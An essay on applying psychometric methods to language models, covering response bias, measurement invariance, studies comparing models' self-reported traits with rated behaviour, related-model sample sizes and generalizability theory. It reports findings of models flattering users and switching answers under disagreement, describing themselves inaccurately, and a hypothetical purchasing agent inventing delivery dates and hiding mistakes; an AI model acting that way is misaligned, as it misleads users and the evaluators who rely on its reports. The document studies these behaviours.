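Nobody has explained where the bias comes from. Training models to please their users might make them agree too readily, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models leaned towards agreement by up to 1.5 points on the scale. But in the panel of 56, some models leaned high and others low. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme leanings towards one answer in current models and cites a study in which models favoured "no" in English.

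A model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less stable across questionnaires and tasks. It could still help predict behaviour. For example, a model that prefers the first option in a gamble may also prefer the first supplier on a list, which would matter to anyone using it as a purchasing agent. But a preference for the first option is poor evidence that the model is adventurous.

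### Differences that remain after removing bias

If most of the variation on human tests is bias, it might seem that models have no individual character to measure. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested this with a much simpler task. They asked ten open models, with 14 to 235 billion weights, to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or morally good the thing named is. Each model rated every word five times on every scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The analysis splits each rating into five parts:

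rating = overall average + word effect + model effect + model-by-word effect + noise

The word effect is the part of the ratings that the models share. For example, they rate "funeral" as less pleasant than "holiday". The model effect is response bias, since it shifts all of one model's ratings by the same amount. The model-by-word effect is the difference between a model's rating of a particular word and the rating predicted from the model's general leaning and the word's average. The repeated ratings separate this effect from noise. This statistical model is called a crossed random-effects model, "crossed" because every AI model rates every word.

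The model-by-word effect accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. In simulated data with no such effect, the analysis never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to it. A model's deviations were also related across scales. When Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, they explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as when they used another model's deviations.

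This is compatible with the study of 56 models, which Wulff also worked on. In the formula for the personality test, e includes a model's particular reaction to a particular item. The 81% to 90% is a share of a total that excludes e, so the two studies' percentages have different denominators. Models may differ little in general traits such as extraversion and still differ reliably in how they respond to specific things.

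If so, a developer would learn more from testing a model in many specific situations than from one overall score. But rating the word "promise" is very different from keeping a promise, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks predict behaviour or even persist when the words appear in a conversation.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal standard for deciding whether a test works the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, use the definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the attribute it measures, and g the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is measurement invariant if

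F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every set of answers, every level y of the attribute and every group g. F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once we know how extraverted a test-taker is, knowing whether it is a person or a model shouldn't change our expectations about its answers.

Researchers usually check weaker versions, using a linear equation for each item:

answer to item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

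The loading, λ, is how strongly answers to the item depend on the attribute, and the intercept, α, is the expected answer when the attribute is at zero. Configural invariance requires only that the same items go with the same attributes in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and researchers normally need it before comparing the groups' average scores.

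The 56-model study implies that the full definition is not met when people are compared with models. At the same trait level, models' answers would be more spread out than people's, because the models' biases differ more. The averages could still be similar. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on one Big Five questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that always answers "agree" scores 3 on any balanced scale, so a human-like average is very weak evidence of a human-like personality.

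Their worked example uses the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading is .60, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 one hundred times, the loading was .25, or about 6% of the variance.

That comparison sets differences between people against variation within one model, which makes it less convincing. Judging by the mood studies, one human who took the questionnaire a hundred times might not reproduce the .60 either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they did it because the alternative requires a representative sample of models, which nobody knows how to define. The 56-model study makes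 a fairer comparison, because it sets differences between models against differences between people.

A developer who compares models only with each other can ignore the human group, but still needs the test to work the same way in each model. On an unbalanced questionnaire, two models with the same traits but different biases get different scores.

### Borrowing the tests and borrowing the methods

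Sühr and colleagues compare giving a chatbot a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, and the scores lose their established meaning outside that population. Sühr and colleagues therefore ask researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop new ones for AI.

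The paper argues against using human tests on AI models, but it relies throughout on psychometric methods, such as factor analysis and invariance checks, and recommends them for building replacement tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had already drawn the same distinction between the methods and the tests. It promotes psychometrics as a foundation for AI evaluation but warns that human tests may mislead. For instance, quick thinking is often a sign of intelligence in people, but a small model usually answers faster than a large one without being more intelligent.

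Wang and colleagues propose identifying the attributes that explain how AI systems perform, writing items that measure them, and then checking that the scores are reliable and predict something that matters. For the purchasing agent, a developer could first check old logs to see whether inventing delivery dates tends to go with hiding mistakes. If it does, the developer could write test conversations that tempt a model to do either, and compare the scores with logs that weren't used to design the test.

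They are too optimistic when they write that if a system had excellent communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, evaluators could confidently predict its work as a medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. They report no validity coefficient to support this, and even structured interviews have a validity of only .42 for people.

Whether a developer needs to identify an attribute depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about a criterion, which someone can measure directly, from claims about a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning ability. If accuracy on Olympiad problems predicts accuracy on textbook algebra, it is useful for that purpose even if nobody can say what ability the problems measure. The claim "models that score higher in the game keep more agreements" needs evidence from logs,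 while "this model is cooperative" also needs evidence that the game measures cooperativeness and little else. Salaudeen also co-wrote the paper against human tests, so the two positions are closer than that paper's title suggests.

I would expect the narrower claim to be enough for many purchasing decisions, but it is fragile.

If the score predicts behaviour only because of a shared habit, such as a preference for option A, changing the format could remove the correlation.

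Other researchers think critics make too much of invariance. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls it "trivial and irrelevant" as a sign of what a model can do, because human samples often fail the same checks. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, likewise notes that the human survey behind such comparisons lacks scalar invariance across populations. This objection is strongest when a model is playing the part of a person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's Big Five answers with those of models given background information about those people. With several kinds of background information, the items grouped in Gemma-4-31B-it's answers as they do in people's. Qwen 3.5 Plus failed this check with one kind, and passed with some others only after the researchers removed items.

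A model's ability to imitate many people well is little help to a developer who wants to know how the model itself will act. This failure also matters even though tests fail between human groups, because the discrepancy is much bigger than a badly translated phrase would cause. The forward and reverse means moved in opposite directions among people but moved together among models.

New tests would avoid questions about parties and nerves, but their developers would still need many different models to calibrate them. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many are adapted from very few originals. Even a well-calibrated questionnaire would not show whether models behave as they describe themselves.

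## Twenty-five models: questionnaire scores against rated behaviour

To test whether models behave as they describe themselves, a researcher has to give many models a questionnaire, observe how the same models act, and correlate the two. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, and registered the plan before collecting data. The correlation is a validity coefficient like those calculated for employees, but calculated across models.

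Earlier comparisons used questionnaires designed for humans, so a weak correlation might only have meant that extraversion is the wrong trait to measure in a chatbot. Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering users and adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 are statements that a model rates from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together across test-takers, to sort 100 of the statements into five scales.

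For the criterion, each model responded five times to each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the resulting 2,500 responses, but none rated a model from its own developer. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the responses, giving a median of 37 ratings per model. Contreras treats the human ratings as the main criterion because judge models may share habits with the models they rate.

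| Scale | What a high scorer claims | Self-report with human ratings (95% interval) | Human with judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings, corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | Withholds its own judgment | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
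| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers and offers | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .53 | .31 | .71 |

Self-report correlated with human ratings at .09 on average (interval −.07 to .18). Human ratings correlated at .51 with judge models' ratings, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see. Guardedness is the clearest example of self-report failing, because its human ratings were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average for the models, but its human rating was almost two standard deviations above average.

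Verbosity is a partial exception. Questionnaire scores correlated .40 with the human ratings, which were so unreliable that even a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of only about .56. The observed correlation is 71% of that. But models with higher verbosity scores hardly wrote more words (r = .12). If the scale predicts anything, it is probably how much unrequested material a model adds.

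Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's. A developer who relied on judge models alone would have concluded that the scale worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant, and would not be significant after correcting for the five scales tested.

Questionnaires don't predict people's behaviour strongly either. The models' corrected correlations in the table average .15, compared with .21 for conscientiousness questionnaires in employment research and about .10 for general questionnaires on emotional stability and extraversion. But the questionnaires for people were used to predict overall job performance, whereas Contreras asked models about particular habits and then had people rate the same habits, which ought to be easier to predict.

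### Why reliable scales failed to predict

All five scales had an alpha of at least .930, and models' scores in the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or more with their scores in the last 15. An employer would consider these figures very good. But alpha only measures how consistently the items rank the models, and the correlation between runs only measures whether each model's scores are repeatable. If a model's answers always describe it as cautious, its score will be reliable even if it helps with every dubious request.

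People who describe themselves can draw on memories of what they have done. A model normally has no record of its earlier conversations, so its answers must come from training, including training in how a helpful assistant should sound. Contreras suggests that this training can produce a coherent self-description without making the model behave consistently with it.

The retained items suggest a further problem. Contreras reverse-worded about half of the statements, but the factor analysis kept and grouped them according to how models answered. On at least four of the five scales, every retained item counts in the same direction. Agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items lowers the score, while agreeing with any of the ten boldness items raises it. Some of the items contradict each other. A model scores higher on boldness if it says it adds reminders that individual situations differ,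 and also if it says it states things plainly without qualification.

A model that tends to agree with items would therefore look bold, guarded and unresponsive, whatever it is really like. Meyer and colleagues found the same weakness in unbalanced human questionnaires, where it also produced high alphas. Some correlations between the scales fit this explanation: −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, −.64 between deference and guardedness, and .43 between responsiveness and deference. Other pairs are only weakly related, so a tendency to agree can't explain everything. Contreras accepts that this tendency may inflate alpha, but reports gaps of no more than 0.22 points between forward and reverse items. But an average gap can be small if some models tend to give high ratings and others low ones.

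Earlier versions of the study reported a positive correlation between self-reported guardedness and behaviour, which disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error. Those versions had scored each item in the direction Contreras intended when writing it, but the intended directions belonged to 12 different topics and didn't match the five scales. The old and new guardedness scores correlate at −.42.

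The 60 situational items covered the same 12 topics as the statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. These scores clearly failed to predict behaviour, but the problems with keying and format make the study weaker evidence that every questionnaire would fail.

### Advice on dilemmas, and a card game

Contreras's 20 requests only loosely matched the questionnaire. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study led from Google, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) derived the behavioural test from the questionnaire itself. They took 155 statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote each as a claim about the advice a model gives. A language model then wrote dilemmas to test each claim, each with two possible actions. In one, a user has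 five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every dilemma, which left 2,262. Ten more people chose the better action in each. The 25 models answered each dilemma 20 times and had to recommend one of the two actions.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. This gap is limited evidence against the self-ratings, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. More attractive impulsive options would have made the models look more impulsive without changing their self-ratings.

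The ranking of the models is better evidence, since a validity coefficient depends on how test-takers compare with one another. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-ratings often failed to predict which models showed more of a trait. They show this in scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so the result is hard to compare with the .09. They used only dilemmas on which people were divided, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency. The relation was even weaker when they included all the dilemmas.

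In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation. The models also did tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyping, two kinds of honesty about their own confidence, and how readily they gave in to a user who disagreed. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50%. Larger models tended to match the human direction more often, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations matching.

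Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but they measured variation within each model. They fitted a separate regression for each one, using the variation in its answers across three system prompts, three randomness settings and repeated runs. This tests whether a model behaves differently when it describes itself differently, which doesn't help a developer choose between models. The benchmark is also questionable, because the expected directions come largely from comparisons between people, and a relation between people can reverse within one person, as it did with the typists.

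In the study's experiment with instructions, telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to users. However, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports can predict behaviour within a single conversation.

### How much 25 models can show

If the true correlation between a test and behaviour is .30, about the level of a good employment test, a study of 25 independent models would fail to find a significant correlation about seven times in ten. A researcher would need about 85 models to detect it with 80% probability. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40, the figure for verbosity, would take about 50 models.

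For 25 models, as for 25 people, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from −.11 to .62. The test could therefore be useless for predicting behaviour, or as good as the best combination of six employment tests.

Small samples also exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. With 25 models, a correlation has to be about .40 to be significant, so if the true value is .30, every significant positive result overstates it. Registering the plan in advance and publishing a mostly negative result, as Contreras did, protects well against this.

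Even these intervals may be too narrow. For an observed correlation of .40, the standard formula gives a range from .01 to .69. Contreras resampled the 25 models 10,000 times and got −.18 to .70 for verbosity. The lower limit is probably so much lower because a few models strongly influence the correlation.

The average over all five scales is more precise because errors on different scales partly cancel out. Its upper limit of .18 is decent evidence that self-reports on this questionnaire don't generally correlate at .30 with the human ratings, but the average doesn't help a developer who cares about one particular trait.

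### Related models count for less

These calculations treat the models as independent, but Contreras's sample includes four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, and two from DeepSeek. Three planned models were difficult to access, so Contreras replaced them with GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which increased the number of closely related models in the sample.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of such relatedness. If N models come in families of m, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, then an average over all of them is as precise as an average over this many independent models:

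effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 30 models in six families of five and ρ = .5, the effective number of models is 30 / 3, or 10. The loss is smaller for a validity coefficient, because the product of two family correlations, one for the test scores and one for the behaviour, replaces ρ. If both are .5, the 30 models count as 15. If both are about .7, they count as 10, and an observed correlation of .30 has an interval from −.41 to .78.

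Correlation between related models affects Contreras's sample less because 13 of the 17 developers supplied only one model. If models from the same family correlate at .5, the sample is equivalent to about 20 independent models. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that models from different developers are unrelated.

The right value of ρ depends on the behaviour, and there is little evidence about it. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected models' responses when added to a prompt. These rankings were almost uncorrelated between model families, but correlated at .44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini. That is close to the assumed .5, though it comes from a single pair of models.

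*Hidden Clones* (2026) found more resemblance among 17 models that answer questions about images. Their right and wrong answers correlated at .67 within families and .53 between them, and the paper calculated that the 17 were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every model, just as some exam questions are hard for every student, so the figure overstates the problem for a validity study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

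Models from the same developer resemble each other even in trivial tasks. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a program that identifies 51 models from the sequences of whole numbers they produce. When the program is given four or five answers, its remaining errors are all between models from the same developer.

Francis Galton raised the same difficulty about human societies in 1889. Societies may share customs because they inherited or borrowed them from one another, so a researcher can't count each society as separate evidence. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains how this problem, now called Galton's problem, affects comparisons between languages.

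Suppose one developer trains its models both to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to keep agreements with suppliers, while another trains for neither. If each developer releases five sizes of model, cooperation in the game will correlate very strongly with keeping agreements across the ten models. But that correlation comes from a single difference between two developers. A third developer could train its models to cooperate in the game without making them any more reliable with suppliers.

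*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes two remedies that other sciences have tried. The older one is to choose a balanced sample, for example one language per family. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this by choosing one model from each of ten series when they measured agreement between models. However, a balanced sample leaves few test-takers. If Contreras had used one model per developer, only 17 models would have remained, and an observed correlation of .30 would have an interval from −.21 to .68.

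Biologists developed the newer remedy, which keeps all the cases and accounts for their family tree in the statistical analysis. Developers rarely disclose enough about training to draw such a tree for AI models, but *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs one from the models' outputs. It treats the words a model produces after a given text much as geneticists treat variants of a gene. The resulting trees reproduce known model families and help predict benchmark scores.

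As a simpler check, Contreras repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. The verbosity correlation stayed between .20 and .47, so no single developer's models produced it. But leaving out a developer doesn't make the remaining models any more independent of each other.

### Which population do the models come from?

In a hiring study, the population is the people who might apply for the job. Researchers who study models usually test the ones they can access. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used nine models, chosen because they were available through official or authorised interfaces and covered the major providers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used 17, including five Qwen models and four sizes of Gemma 3. Both sets are reasonable for comparing particular models, but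 neither is a random sample from a larger group.

If the population were defined as the leading models on sale in early 2026, Contreras would have tested a large share of it, so sampling error would matter less and the .09 coefficient would come close to describing the market. But a validity coefficient for that population has limited practical value. Employers need one because they can't try out every applicant for a year, whereas a firm choosing among 25 models can test them all on a sample of its own work.

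A developer who wants to forecast the behaviour of next year's model needs a test more, but that model doesn't belong to that population. Nor is it a random draw from existing models, because its developer will choose the training data and methods partly in response to how earlier models behaved, and may train it on the test. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers can safely generalise to the same model used with similar prompts. It regards generalising to all language models as an open problem, partly because the models are not independent systems.

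Researchers could partly test whether a result carries over to newer models by estimating the relation between test scores and behaviour in older models, then checking how well it predicts the behaviour of newer ones. Even if it predicted well, the relation might not hold for a model trained in a new way. Contreras tested all 25 models within a few weeks and didn't separate older models from newer ones.

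### When training makes models alike

Developers train their models towards similar conduct, which can leave too little variation for a test to predict. On Contreras's 1-to-5 deference scale, every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98. Contreras concludes that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. But agreeing with any of the 26 items lowers the score, and many are hard for an assistant to disagree with, such as one about matching the length of a response to the complexity of the question.

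The study of dilemmas offers better evidence because it measured behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models. On average, at least 83% of the models gave the majority answer among the ten, even on dilemmas that divided people evenly. If each model had tossed a coin, the average would have been about 62%.

Researchers disagree more about how similar models are in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the claim and found no such split. It also showed that between 20% and 32% of paired answers with different ideas passed the original similarity threshold simply because they answered the same prompt. It leaves open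 whether the effect is real. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) avoided the disputed threshold by comparing models with people, and found that most pairs of models resemble each other more than people do.

Chat training probably contributes to this. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after chat training and found that the spread of their questionnaire scores fell by 40% or more. This is only indirect evidence that the models became more alike, because the spread also includes differences between prompts and repeated runs.

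If training halved the standard deviation of test scores, a validity coefficient of .30 would fall to about .16. Psychologists can correct for this range restriction in people because a more varied group of applicants exists, but there may be no such group of models. If every model on sale has had similar training, .16 is the right figure for choosing among them, because the corrected figure of .30 would apply only to a more varied set of models than the one available.

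Range restriction is not a good explanation for all of Contreras's results. The models' self-reported guardedness ranged from 2.77 to 4.67, and people saw fairly reliable differences in how cautious the models were, but the correlation between self-reported guardedness and perceived caution was still −.14.

A narrow range of behaviour may be acceptable to a buyer. If every available purchasing agent keeps between 98% and 99% of its agreements, a test that can't rank them does little harm unless broken agreements are very costly. The narrow range is a bigger problem for the developer of the next agent, because a new training method could produce a model that keeps only 80% of its agreements. A correlation among models that all keep at least 98% would give the developer little basis for predicting that.

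## Eleven models tested within and across conversations

Contreras gave each model the questionnaire in one conversation and the everyday requests in another. That makes sense if both conversations measure the same test-taker, which is a safer assumption about an employee than about a model that starts each conversation from scratch.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, published in June 2026, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues measured behaviour either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one. They asked four questions about 11 models.

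1. Does a model's self-report predict its behaviour when both occur in the same conversation?
2. Do questions about one specific behaviour predict it better than Big Five questions?
3. Does the relation survive when the self-report and the behaviour occur in separate conversations?
4. If it doesn't, can a persona (a character for the model to play) restore it?

Each model did four tasks. In a card game, it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. Its score was how often it switched. In the honesty task, it rated its confidence in its answers to factual questions, then rated that confidence again on review. The last task was a written implicit-association test, which measures how closely a test-taker's associations follow stereotypes.

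### Questions about one behaviour

A Big Five item describes what someone is like in general, for example "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The specific items came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intentions are the most direct predictor of what they do. One item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, while broad traits rarely correlate above .20.

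Each task had two versions of its specific questionnaire, each about a different policy, such as playing the card game cautiously or chasing gains. Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model with both versions under 27 combinations of randomness setting, random seed and system prompt. They correlated self-report with behaviour across each model's 54 runs, then averaged the correlations over models.

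When the test and the behavioural task were in the same conversation, the specific items correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, excluding the implicit-association test. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at .06 or .07. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Kocielnik and colleagues describe a correlation of .40 as reaching the human benchmark. But the human figure is a correlation across people, whereas theirs is across runs of a single model, and the two kinds of correlation can even have opposite signs. The comparison with the Big Five was also uneven, because only the specific items named the policy on which the behaviour was scored. Kocielnik and colleagues did this deliberately to find out whether specificity helps.

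A more serious concern is that a questionnaire about playing carefully may act as an instruction to play carefully. On every task except the card game, a model's 54 runs formed two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between the two questionnaires rather than finer differences in how strongly the model endorsed a policy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that bigger changes in self-report between policies went with bigger changes in behaviour in the card game (r = .46) but not for sycophancy (r = −.02).

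### Moving the questionnaire to another conversation

For the third question, the researchers kept the same settings but measured the behaviour in a new conversation, so the questionnaire answers were no longer in the model's context. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour in the same conversation as the questionnaire predicted its behaviour in a new one.

| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement with behaviour in the other |
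|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit association | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (r = .59), so the behaviour must have changed. After a questionnaire about independent judgment, the models almost never switched their answers. They switched 43% of the time after one about deferring when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire. Three models, including Qwen3 235B, went from almost never switching to switching in most cases.

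Even a Big Five questionnaire, which didn't mention deferring to anyone, lowered the switching rate from 55% to 17% and raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. An auditor who gives a model a personality test and then checks for sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore badly underestimate how sycophantic it is with customers. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict deployed behaviour.

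The average correlation for honesty, .53, looks better but depends on Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlations were between .86 and .97. Seven of the other eight models were at .15 or below. A developer using one of those seven would learn little from its self-report of honesty.

The implicit-association result also held across conversations, but it was negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to what happens when people try hard to suppress a prejudice and show more of it as a result. They suggest that safety training changes what models report about themselves more than it changes their associations.

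The scoring method may instead explain the negative correlation. The study scored behaviour by how well it matched the policy in the questionnaire, and the models' associations were about equally stereotyped whichever questionnaire they had answered. The same stereotyped answers would score low against a policy of "unbiased categorization" and high against a policy of answering fast and intuitively. If a model endorses the unbiased policy more strongly, as most safety-trained models would, its correlation is negative even if every run is equally biased. When the researchers compared matched runs using the raw bias score, the correlation was +.16.

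Kocielnik and colleagues also compared models with one another, and suggest that self-reports could help a developer choose one. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game (standardised slope .63). But this was one of eight trait-and-task pairs tested on only 11 models, and the only other significant slope was in the opposite direction to the one the researchers predicted. The neuroticism result would need to be repeated with many more models.

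### Assigned personas

To answer the fourth question, Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 character descriptions to play. This made self-reports much more repeatable. For openness, the correlation between a model's scores in separate conversations rose from .01 to .61. Behaviour did not become much more repeatable. Its correlation across separate conversations rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had failed the separate-conversation test passed it with the character descriptions.

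In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured how far a persona can determine a score. They told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, using three equivalent wordings of each description. The models then wrote about a working day and filled in a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Self-reported scores averaged 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in these scores, the choice of model for 0.3% and the wording for 0.5%.

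The 92.3% would have been smaller if the personas had been more alike. Still, a reader of one of these completed questionnaires would learn a lot about the persona and almost nothing about which model was playing it.

The characters also had less effect on behaviour as conversations went on. Over 18 turns, self-reports for the high persona stayed level, but other AI models' ratings of its behaviour fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18. A persona may therefore shape a model's questionnaire answers without reliably shaping its later behaviour.

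These results suggest that what counts as the test-taker depends on the behaviour. For implicit associations, it is the model, because the behaviour hardly changes between conversations. For sycophancy, it is closer to the model in a particular conversation, because earlier text can reverse the behaviour. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the variation in each behaviour is due to the model rather than the conversation.

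### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, after whom psychologists named alpha, set out a method for this with colleagues in 1972. They called it generalizability theory. A researcher first chooses what the test is supposed to distinguish, such as students or models. The researcher then observes each one under several conditions, and estimates how much of the variance comes from real differences and how much from the conditions. Suppose a developer tests several models in the same set of contexts and repeats each test several times. Each result then splits much as the word ratings did in Kriegmair and Wulff's study, with contexts in place of words:

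score = overall average + model effect + context effect + model-by-context effect + residual

The model effect there was response bias, but here it is the lasting difference the developer wants to measure. The residual is the variation from run to run.

If the aim is to rank models, the context effect does no harm, because every model faces the same contexts. The model-by-context effect does, since a model may look good only because the chosen contexts happened to suit it. Writing M, I and R for the variances of the model effect, the model-by-context effect and the residual, with c contexts and k runs in each:

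generalizability coefficient = M / (M + I/c + R/(c × k))

The coefficient is the share of variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. With invented values of M = 10, I = 40 and R = 50 for the cooperation score, one run in one context gives a coefficient of 10 / (10 + 40 + 50), or .10. Ten runs in each of 20 contexts give 10 / (10 + 2 + 0.25), or about .82.

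The table shows what else the developer could do with the same 200 runs per model.

| Contexts | Runs in each | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | .20 |
| 5 | 40 | .55 |
| 20 | 10 | .82 |
| 200 | 1 | .96 |

New contexts are again more useful than reruns, because they average out the model's reactions to particular contexts as well as the run-to-run noise. With only one run per context, though, the developer can't separate these two sources of error, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains in applying the theory to AI benchmarks. A small pilot with a few runs in each context lets the developer separate them.

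The coefficient can serve as the test's reliability in Spearman's attenuation formula. If lasting cooperativeness correlates at .50 with a perfectly measured criterion, a single round of the game would correlate with that criterion at about .16, and the 20-context version at about .45. A low validity coefficient from a one-prompt test is therefore poor evidence that models have no lasting differences.

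To use the formula, the developer also has to specify what the test should measure about the model. Suppose the developer has already fixed the purchasing agent's instructions and only wants to know which model does best with them. The model's reaction to those instructions is then part of what is being measured, so the term I moves into the numerator. One run gives (10 + 40) / (10 + 40 + 50), or .50, and ten runs give .91. Ten runs with those instructions are therefore a good test of the model in that job, though the same data are a poor test of the model in general.

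If the developer needs to know how often a model cooperates, and not just whether it cooperates more than other models, the context effect also matters. With a context variance of 60 and 20 contexts, it adds another 60/20 = 3 to the denominator, which lowers the value from .82 to .66.

All of this depends on an estimate of M, which more runs do little to improve. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that researchers can estimate the error terms from tens of thousands of observations, but get only one observation of M per model. If the estimate of 10 came from 11 unrelated models, its 95% interval would run from about 5 to 31 even with unlimited testing. The coefficient of .82 could then be anywhere between .68 and .93, and related models would widen the range.

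### How much belongs to the model in practice

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) estimated these components in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each response, a measure psychologists call fluency.

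| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Within one model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

With these shares, a single response to a single prompt would give a generalizability coefficient of about .64 for originality and .54 for fluency, well above the .10 in the invented example. Ten prompts with ten runs each would raise both to about .97. Models do seem to differ in lasting ways on this task, and a test of moderate length can detect those differences.

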